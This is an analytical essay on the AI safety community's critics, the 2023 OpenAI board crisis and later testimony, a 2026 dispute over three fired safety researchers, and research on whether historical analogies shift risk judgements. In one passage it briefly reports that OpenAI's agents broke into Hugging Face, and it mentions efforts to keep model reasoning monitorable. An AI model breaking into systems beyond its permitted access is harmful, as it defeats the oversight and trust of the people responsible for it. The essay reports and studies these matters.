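Some histories of the AI safety community come from its critics. A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in the journal *First Monday* describes it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four areas of its work. Online forums and career advisers bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs. Forecasters express beliefs about the future as numbers. Researchers write papers that turn the same concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on the questions that funders consider important. These activities support one another, and members carry the resulting ideas into companies, universities and government. Money helped the ideas spread, especially in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums shortly before his exchange collapsed.

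Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint from inside the AI safety community. Open Philanthropy once held a contest for essays that might change its views, and he says it gave all the prize money to people who argued that advanced AI would arrive later and pose less risk, shortly before events pointed the other way. He thinks the funder rewarded disagreement it found comfortable. Ahmed and colleagues would presumably recognise this mechanism, although they do not share his view of what the funder got wrong.

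Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety researchers often share houses, friends and donors, and publish on their own forums because journals are too slow. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, compares academics' old distrust of them to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". In the researchers' defence, the article says the community worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its members naturally know one another, and that academics also marry each other often enough to have a name for the problem of finding two jobs in one town. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

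A study of how people came to hold a belief cannot show that the belief is false. Ahmed and colleagues say only that understanding the culture is necessary for evaluating its claims, and one reader from the community complained that their introduction never got to the point. Their study is still useful in practice because it shows that many members learned of the danger from the same books, forums and advisers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the view independently. The same holds for the community's critics, who also read and cite one another.

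In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, also published in *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, once a member of the movement, trace the pursuit of human-level AI much further back, to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The acronym covers seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading eugenicist, and later transhumanists hoped to improve humanity through technology. Some of their successors came to see superintelligent AI as the way to a utopia, but also feared it might prevent one. In this account, the people building such machines and the people warning against them share the same intellectual origins, so the safety community helped cause the danger it describes.

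Several of these links are real. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' mailing list as a young man. But a list of connections does not show how much each one mattered. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, objected that the acronym presents people who disagree about a great deal as a conspiracy and leaves out the movement's left wing. The history also does not explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, since neither came from these circles and both had spent years unconvinced by them. An idea's origins do not show whether it is true, and the same applies to the dates showing that company heads did not invent AI risk.

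Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but nobody can fully test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list the conditions under which it must work. They want companies to build systems for defined tasks instead. If companies followed that advice, they would also stop building the machines that Yudkowsky fears.

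## What lessons have been drawn from the OpenAI board crisis of 2023?

Gebru's departure from Google raised doubts about whether a company will listen to critics on its staff. OpenAI seemed to have a stronger safeguard, a board with the legal power to overrule the commercial side of the company and dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back in his job within five days. The directors explained so little that other people supplied their own explanations, and some of these became founding narratives. Several participants testified under oath in 2026, so researchers can now check those early explanations against the testimony.

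### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a column Casey Newton wrote for Platformer during the crisis, the founders considered an ordinary start-up but did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. They set out to raise $1 billion, which turned out to be far too little for training large language models. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft eventually put in $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still governed everything and had a duty to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefited humanity. Most directors were independent and held no shares.

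By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which had hindered its work, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned.

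Over the weekend, talks about Altman's return failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a research unit of their own. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed.

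The letter's most striking accusation was that the directors had told executives it "would be consistent with the mission" to allow the company to be destroyed. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* quoted the passage, which the signatories offered as proof that the board was unfit to oversee OpenAI. Someone who believes that AGI could kill everyone might read it the opposite way, since a nonprofit that exists to protect humanity should be willing to close a dangerous company. The passage has the same interpretative flexibility as Minsky and Papert's theorems.

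### Fear, trust, incompetence or money

One early account described the dismissal as a revolt by people who were afraid of AI. On the Saturday, Sutskever told staff that the dismissal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity, and some concluded that he thought the company was moving too fast. Fortune (2023) repeated a Bloomberg report that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products. Reuters reported that a research project called Q*, which could do basic mathematics, might have alarmed the board, though other sources soon played this down.

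CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (30 November 2023) described a struggle between Toner's caution and Altman's haste. It quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who thought the crisis had come from trying to slow AI down and would speed it up instead. On this view, efforts at caution can increase the risk. But the crisis supports this lesson only if the directors were trying to slow AI down. Shear, OpenAI's new interim chief executive, denied this on the Sunday after Altman's removal, writing that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement on safety.

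A second version, the board's own, was about whether it could trust Altman. It became OpenAI's official history in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's original announcement had accurately given its reasons. This finding means that the directors' distrust was sincere, but not necessarily justified, and the lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

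A committee of the new board commissioned the review. OpenAI published only a summary, and *The Washington Post* reported that employees had no confidential way to give the lawyers information. Yet according to the summary, the defeated directors told the truth about their motives and acted within their powers.

People who agree that the crisis was about trust can still disagree about the danger. The new board treated the crisis as a management problem. It restored Altman's seat, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Toner and McCauley responded that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight were unacceptable, as Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts. If they were right about Altman, committees and policies would be of limited use, because a board depends on its chief executive for much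 of what it knows.

Another account of the dismissal focuses on the board's incompetence. Newton wrote that the board had "botched its role badly", and that its silence had allowed Altman to become the hero. WilmerHale's lawyers found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. One could conclude that a board can control an AI company if it prepares properly, but Newton thought the directors would have lost even if they had explained themselves well, because Altman was popular and ChatGPT had made the nonprofit an afterthought to its own employees.

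In one account of the crisis, money defeated nonprofit control. Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who followed Altman, so employees risked little by threatening to leave, and the threat was credible. Employees could also own a stake in OpenAI, which investors had valued at up to $90 billion. If such pressures will overpower any board, nobody should rely on a company's internal oversight to stop a dangerous project, and governments or other outsiders have to provide the restraint.

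But nobody has shown that money was why 747 people signed. They may have liked Altman, thought the directors incompetent, or found it hard to refuse when everyone around them was signing. Newton saw some truth in the lesson about money, but also imagined that Altman could have kept his board's confidence by concentrating on OpenAI. Altman had been promoting a cryptocurrency project, raising an investment fund and seeking billions for a company to make AI chips. The chip company might have accelerated AI considerably, which was an obvious conflict for the head of an organisation meant to develop it cautiously.

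### What the witnesses said under oath

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose to enrich themselves. He asked for both men to be removed and for about $150 billion to go to the nonprofit. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it, and was now trying to harm a competitor. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk's lawyers used the 2023 crisis to attack Altman's honesty, although it was not the subject of the suit.

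Sutskever testified on 11 May. CNA reports that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had gathered evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". At the board's request, he put this evidence into a 52-page document. He said that Altman had undermined executives and set them against one another, and that such conduct did not help any grand goal, including creating safe AGI.

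The court had heard Murati's recorded testimony the week before. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) describes her complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. She had still wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

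Altman called the episode an "incredible betrayal". According to Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, when Musk's lawyer asked Altman about former colleagues' accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony.

This evidence best supports the version about trust. Sutskever compiled his document before the dismissal, so he did not invent his complaints afterwards to explain a failed coup. Murati described much the same behaviour. But their accounts are not independent. Sutskever said the two of them had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Murati supplied screenshots of internal messages for the case against him.

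Both witnesses, Sutskever and Musk, had also founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever had a reason to defend his vote but also to protect OpenAI, because he still held shares in it worth about $7 billion. Musk's interest was simpler, since he owned one of the competitors.

The idea that Q* frightened the board into acting looks weaker, because Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for a year. But the testimony makes it harder to separate trust from safety as neatly as WilmerHale's lawyers did. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication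 with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence needs more caution.

Such reports could trouble even a director who does not fear superintelligence. If a chief executive can misstate which models have been through a safety review, the board cannot tell whether the review is working. So the dismissal may have been about trust, as both the old and new boards said, and still be relevant to how far outsiders should rely on OpenAI's precautions.

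It remains unclear how far fear of AI influenced the other three votes. Board members testified that Altman had resisted their oversight, which would worry a bank's directors just as much. After dismissing him, the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI several years before, would take over OpenAI's leadership. They may have wanted a more cautious company in charge, or just needed someone to run OpenAI before its staff left. Sutskever said he was not excited about the merger.

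The witnesses largely agreed that the board handled the dismissal badly. Observer reports that Sutskever thought the process "seemed rushed". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "amateur city" and said nobody had ever clearly explained to him why Altman was dismissed. Sutskever had spent a year building a case against Altman, but the board had not prepared to present it to the people whose support it needed. Even Murati, who shared much of Sutskever's distrust of Altman, wanted better reasons.

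The testimony also changes the meaning of Sutskever's apology, which in November 2023 looked like a change of mind about Altman. Under oath he called his reversal a "Hail Mary" to save a company that he thought would otherwise be destroyed, and he still described Altman as dishonest. The staff had convinced him that they would leave, without persuading him that he had been wrong. This supports the claim that the board's legal authority had little force without its employees, but not the stronger claim that money motivated the employees.

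The court never decided which version was right. On 18 May, after about two hours, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advice (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict therefore does not prove that Altman was honest or that the for-profit conversion was proper. Musk said he would appeal.

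### Staying, leaving and teaching the story

Eight OpenAI employees known for their concerns about safety left in the months after the crisis, including two whom the company dismissed for alleged leaks. Transformer listed them in May 2024 and reported that four appeared not to have signed the staff letter: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. By the Monday night of the crisis, only 23 of the company's 770 employees (3%) had not signed. Half of those who left therefore appear to have stood apart from their colleagues during the crisis, before there was any settled story about it. Their judgement of OpenAI may have shaped how they saw the crisis at least as much as the reverse.

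Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's changing culture had begun to worry him before November 2023, and that the removal of directors concerned with AGI safety had more or less settled the matter. He resigned the following April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, and gave up shares so that he could criticise it. His account is good evidence that the crisis strengthened one researcher's judgement of risk, though he was recalling events after he had left in protest.

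Leike gave different reasons when he resigned in May 2024. He and Sutskever had led the Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time. He had also called on the board to resign, although he did not sign the staff letter. A researcher could evidently distrust OpenAI's management of risk without thinking that the directors had handled Altman well.

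Effective altruists disagreed about what to learn from the defeat. Toner and McCauley both had links to the movement, and Newton wrote that the affair had turned AI safety advocates into laughing stocks. Some effective altruists wondered whether they should have been better at office politics, while others thought they should have avoided politics and criticised OpenAI openly from the start. When Sutskever left in 2024, some asked whether anyone should still recommend working at OpenAI, and others answered that a company that had gone wrong needed more cautious employees.

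According to Dupré, people inside OpenAI call the crisis "the Blip". The name makes it sound like a brief interruption. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, presents it as much more serious. In 2026 its video channel released a film that recreates the five days, partly with a board game, and treats them as a test that the checks on OpenAI's leaders largely failed. Viewers can then visit a web page that suggests actions to take.

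The channel's first three videos had more than 16 million views in total, so many newcomers may hear the story from this film. The filmmakers approached several former directors and executives but could not get interviews. The film's central claim does not depend on what those people privately thought, because the board did lose. But someone deciding how far to rely on such boards also needs to know whether a better-prepared board would have lost too, and the outcome alone does not show this.

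Journalists also use the crisis to make sense of later disputes. When employees of Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, began leaving for OpenAI, Gizmodo found the affair especially intriguing because of Murati's reported role in Altman's removal. That history makes a better story, but AI companies often poach each other's staff, so the departures can be explained without revenge.

### The people who had left before

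A history of distrust at OpenAI could begin earlier, with the founders of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues in late 2020, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* gives the popular version, calling Anthropic a rival started by an earlier wave of departing safety staff. In fuller versions, they left because Microsoft's money had made OpenAI too commercial to be trusted with safety.

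Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, the most capable language model of its time, so they were not just safety staff. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that they had not left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because they objected to selling products. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. By then Anthropic was selling AI products and had taken billions from Amazon and Google, so a founding story that condemned commerce would have been awkward for him. His memory may also be accurate, and others may have simplified the story.

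The lesson of Anthropic's story is that researchers who distrust a company should build a more careful one. The defeat of OpenAI's board seemed to confirm this, because people who had stayed hoping to restrain the company from within lost their influence in a week. But founding a cautious rival can also add competitive pressure. Newton, citing *The Atlantic*, writes that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 more out of fear that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot than out of confidence in the benefits. If so, the split that produced Anthropic hastened the release that Zilis said had alarmed the board.

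The split also contributed more directly to the crisis. In October 2023, Toner and colleagues published an academic paper that CJR reports Altman thought was too critical of OpenAI and too complimentary about Anthropic. He then allegedly tried to remove Toner from the board. According to reporting summarised by Transformer, he gave one director the false impression that McCauley wanted Toner removed. The directors took this as evidence that he was misleading them.

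Anthropic's founders kept internal oversight. In September 2023, two months before the crisis, the company described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would in time choose a majority of its directors. OpenAI's independent directors had no shares either, and with Sutskever's vote they dismissed Altman. Their experience is a reason to ask whether Anthropic's employees and investors would accept a decision by the trustees that cost them a great deal of money.

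### Three dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang managed a safety programme and had supported a petition asking the American government to slow AI development.

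In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their jobs or leaking to the press. They wrote that OpenAI had been making up the investigation's rules as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so people could spot misbehaviour. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

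Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email account, which she had been given for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end the access, but it had not done so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Korbak said OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and had put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

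OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI did not describe this further breach, saying that it generally kept employment matters private. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which it encouraged, and that it forgave good-faith mistakes. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

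The public evidence does not show who was right. The researchers' account is more detailed and therefore easier to check, but they chose which details to give. OpenAI may have had legal reasons for its silence, or nothing convincing to add.

Some people did interpret the dismissals in light of the company's past. Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company's record made it reasonable to suspect a pretext until OpenAI showed otherwise. He quoted Girish Sastry, a former employee, who accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for the story to fade from "institutional and public memory".

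However, Mowshowitz discussed Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 as the precedent, rather than the board crisis. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. This is a closer match, since in both cases a company dismissed safety researchers and accused them of mishandling information. In 2023, by contrast, the directors dismissed the chief executive and the staff took his side. The board crisis probably contributed to the general distrust of OpenAI, but critics had better cases to cite.

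The clearest echo of 2023 is in the letter's closing lines, which say that OpenAI "is nothing without its people". Hundreds of employees had posted that sentence to demand Altman's return. Korbak, Wang and Balesni used it against the company he now led, to ask that safety researchers be free to speak.

The letter asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable and protect open discussion with other safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed, but Mowshowitz pointed out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so its agreement is very weak evidence of what it will do. Clear written rules about what employees may tell outside evaluators would be better evidence, and he called them a key early test.

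## Is there evidence that such stories change judgements of risk?

Critics of OpenAI who cited its past in October 2026 may already have distrusted the company. It is similarly unclear whether the story shaped the judgement in most uses of a founding narrative, because people rarely write down what they thought before they heard it. In the hardest of the four tests of influence, researchers change the story and see whether the judgement changes too. Psychologists and political scientists have done this with stories about wars and crises since at least 1981, with mixed results. Research on AI has mostly recorded which stories people tell and what they believe, which is much weaker evidence.

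### Munich, Vietnam and an invented crisis

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether a superficial resemblance to a famous event could change a decision. In the paper's best-known experiment, 42 political science students read about an invented international crisis and recommended what the United States should do. Gilovich varied details that had no bearing on the problem. Some students read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars and that officials had met in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. Others read about refugees in small boats and a meeting in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The first group recommended a tougher response, even though they did not consider the crisis any more like the Second World War than the second group did.

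Knowing a subject well did not seem to prevent this effect. In the other two experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

These samples are very small. Even if the 42 students were split into just two equal groups, the true difference between the groups would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a very large effect for a few irrelevant details to have. Small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate its size, because only large differences can be distinguished from chance.

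Later researchers used bigger samples and real events. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, ran four experiments with 1,282 people, mostly in Belgium and Britain. In two of them, participants read one of two lessons about the Second World War, which was blamed either on the harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or on the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938. In what looked like a separate study, they then read an invented news article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear talks with Iran. If people apply such lessons, those who read about Versailles should expect toughness to end badly, and those who read about Munich should expect the same of conciliation. On average they did not. Participants who knew little about current affairs leaned that way, but well-informed ones did not.

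The other two experiments were no clearer. In one, participants read either that American air strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 or that the strikes had prevented something worse. Ghilani and colleagues write that the first group was more pessimistic about Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State. Their table of averages shows the opposite, probably because of a labelling mistake, but the result is unreliable until someone checks it against the published data. The last experiment compared Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum with events before the war in Kosovo and found no effect.

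Across all four experiments, the lesson shifted predictions by 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Among people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below average, the shift was 0.24. Ghilani and colleagues gave people explicit lessons instead of irrelevant details, so they did not directly test Gilovich's result. But their results give good reason to doubt that one reminder of the past has a large effect on most people.

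A story may do more when a leader uses it to defend a decision. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024), 4,444 Americans judged a president's response to a foreign crisis. When the president cited a historical analogy, their belief that he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he cited none. An analogy also worked better than an appeal to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications, so people may have been responding to being given a reason rather than to the history in it.

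Blair and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier experiments found weak effects or none. In one of these, from Chile, comparing police brutality to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet raised support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it, such as those on the left. Shulman (2025) describes how sceptical audiences can reject an analogy by stressing the differences between the cases it compares. If AI researchers respond the same way, a founding narrative will mostly strengthen opinions its listeners already hold.

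### One vivid case against many dull ones

A founding narrative is usually a single memorable case, which people often have to weigh against statistics. In 2020, Traci Freling and colleagues pooled several dozen experiments comparing how anecdotes and statistics influence decisions. Statistics were generally more persuasive, but anecdotes did better when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat or a danger to their own health. Human extinction is as severe as a threat can be, so anecdotes might be unusually persuasive in arguments about AI. But many researchers consider extinction remote and abstract, which would make them respond more like people judging an unemotional question.

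In three experiments reported in *The least likely of times* (2005), researchers asked some participants to recall any instance of an event and others to recall an unusual one. Both groups recalled equally unusual instances, but only those free to recall any instance made extreme forecasts of how they would feel about such events in future. They apparently mistook a memorable case for a typical one. The forecasts were about feelings, not catastrophes, but people could just as easily treat the triumph of neural networks as typical of ideas that experts dismiss.

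### The analogies behind the Vietnam War

In his 1992 book *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied officials who, unlike students in an experiment, had to live with the consequences of their recommendations. He used declassified documents and interviews to examine how Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send in large numbers of ground troops.

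Officials often cited history in secret, with the Korean War among their favourite precedents, and Khong took this as evidence that they weren't using it only to sell their decisions to the public. He also looked for features of the decision that other explanations left out. Fear of communism can explain why Johnson intervened, but not why he chose gradual bombing and a limited build-up over the heavier attacks that some of his generals wanted. The Korean precedent can explain both. It suggested that American troops could save a southern state from a northern one, but that going too far might bring in China, as it had in 1950.

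The decision to fight in Korea was itself based partly on an older story. Ghilani and colleagues quote President Truman telling Congress in July 1950 that the "fateful lesson of the 1930's" was to meet aggression firmly. Fifteen years later, George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued that the war in Vietnam was unlike Korea and closer to the one France had lost there in 1954. President Johnson's other advisers listened but were not persuaded.

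This is the best evidence that remembered history can affect a decision with enormous consequences, but it isn't conclusive. Even a secret memo is an attempt to persuade someone. Officials could also have feared Chinese intervention without thinking about Korea, since China was giving its own warnings at the time.

Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined how members of Congress used Munich and Vietnam in debates over the Gulf War. They concluded that members mostly cited these precedents to justify positions they already held because of ideology and party. Khong could still be right about Johnson's advisers, because they had to design a policy in private, whereas members of Congress were taking sides in public. A laboratory's internal discussion of whether to release a model resembles the advisers' situation, while a public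 quarrel about extinction resembles the debate in Congress. Almost all the available evidence about AI comes from public statements.

### Slow change or a cleverer species

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, to find out why informed people disagree so much about existential risk from AI. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

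The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Expressed as odds, the concerned group's estimate was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end.

Even this movement was not all due to the discussions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and that three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, but the subtitle of the version published in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), mentioned only its "limits".

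Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups in the AI project understood each other's arguments well, and they agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant at 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans by 2045 as the main force shaping the future, but the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

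Rosenberg and colleagues connect the disagreement to two views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world.

These pictures suggest different reference classes, which can lead to very different estimates of risk. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of extinction in the next century is roughly 1/3,002, or about 0.03%, which is lower than even the sceptics' estimate. Comparing humans to the large mammals of Australia or the Americas suggests a much higher risk, because most kinds disappeared after people arrived. Neither comparison fits well. No earlier century had machines that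 could do most human work, so our species has never faced this danger before. The mammals did not build the species that displaced them, and many more kinds survived in Africa than in Australia.

Both pictures are stories about the past that support a risk judgement, but they are about civilisation and evolution, unlike founding narratives of AI research such as those about *Perceptrons* or the AI winters. The project also could not show that either picture caused anyone's estimate, because the institute chose participants who already disagreed, and someone who expects a disaster will naturally find the mammals a better comparison than someone who does not.

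The concerned group also relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this might result from the positions themselves. People who say that something has never happened can point to the record, while people who predict a break with the past have to explain why the record no longer applies. If so, the groups' different uses of history would result from their judgements of risk rather than shape them.

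### The precedents people choose for themselves

Public arguments about AI show a similar preference for the history of technology in general. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses several language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. Yann LeCun's case that catastrophic risks are overstated includes the claim that, throughout history, people have found countermeasures to new technologies. But LeCun gives three separate arguments for his conclusion and only one of them uses this claim, so refuting it would not affect the other two.

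Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligent machine permanently, relied more on the past than LeCun did. His argument was a single chain of steps, and one unstated step was that nobody has ever built complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. A counterexample would therefore damage his argument more than LeCun's. These are only the arguments they gave on a podcast, though, and as Koçak and colleagues point out, the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions.

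Signatories of the 2023 "pause letter" also cited precedents. The letter, which the Future of Life Institute published that March, called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked for a long "AI summer" instead of a rush into "a fall", a play on the term "AI winter" in which the fall stood for danger rather than a shortage of money. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of the early signatories, received contributions from 37, and interviewed 21 of those contributors.

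Two of the precedents came from AI's own past. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, recalled ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that some users became attached to, and said that people had not changed since but AI had become more powerful. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, cited Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want. Other signatories cited precedents from outside AI. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield asked people to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things, and argued that regulation had made aviation both safe and innovative. An anonymous signatory wished that people had understood the effects of the industrial revolution and the internet sooner.

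Struckman and Kupiec asked the signatories to explain their decision after they had signed, so the signatories may have thought of these precedents only afterwards. Barto gave the clearest hint of how experience might affect a judgement. He remembered being excited in the early days when a learning program did something unexpected, but said this no longer seemed so cool once such systems were available to the world. He remembered the early days the same way but judged them differently because the systems were now in use outside the laboratory.

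### What AI experts know about the danger

If a story most influences people who know little about a subject, it matters how much AI researchers know about arguments for catastrophic risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future systems would have no goals of their own, and that people could always switch off a machine that behaved badly. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

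Many of the experts barely knew the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea at all.

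People who knew the term were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse is also plausible, since people who consider a danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the study.

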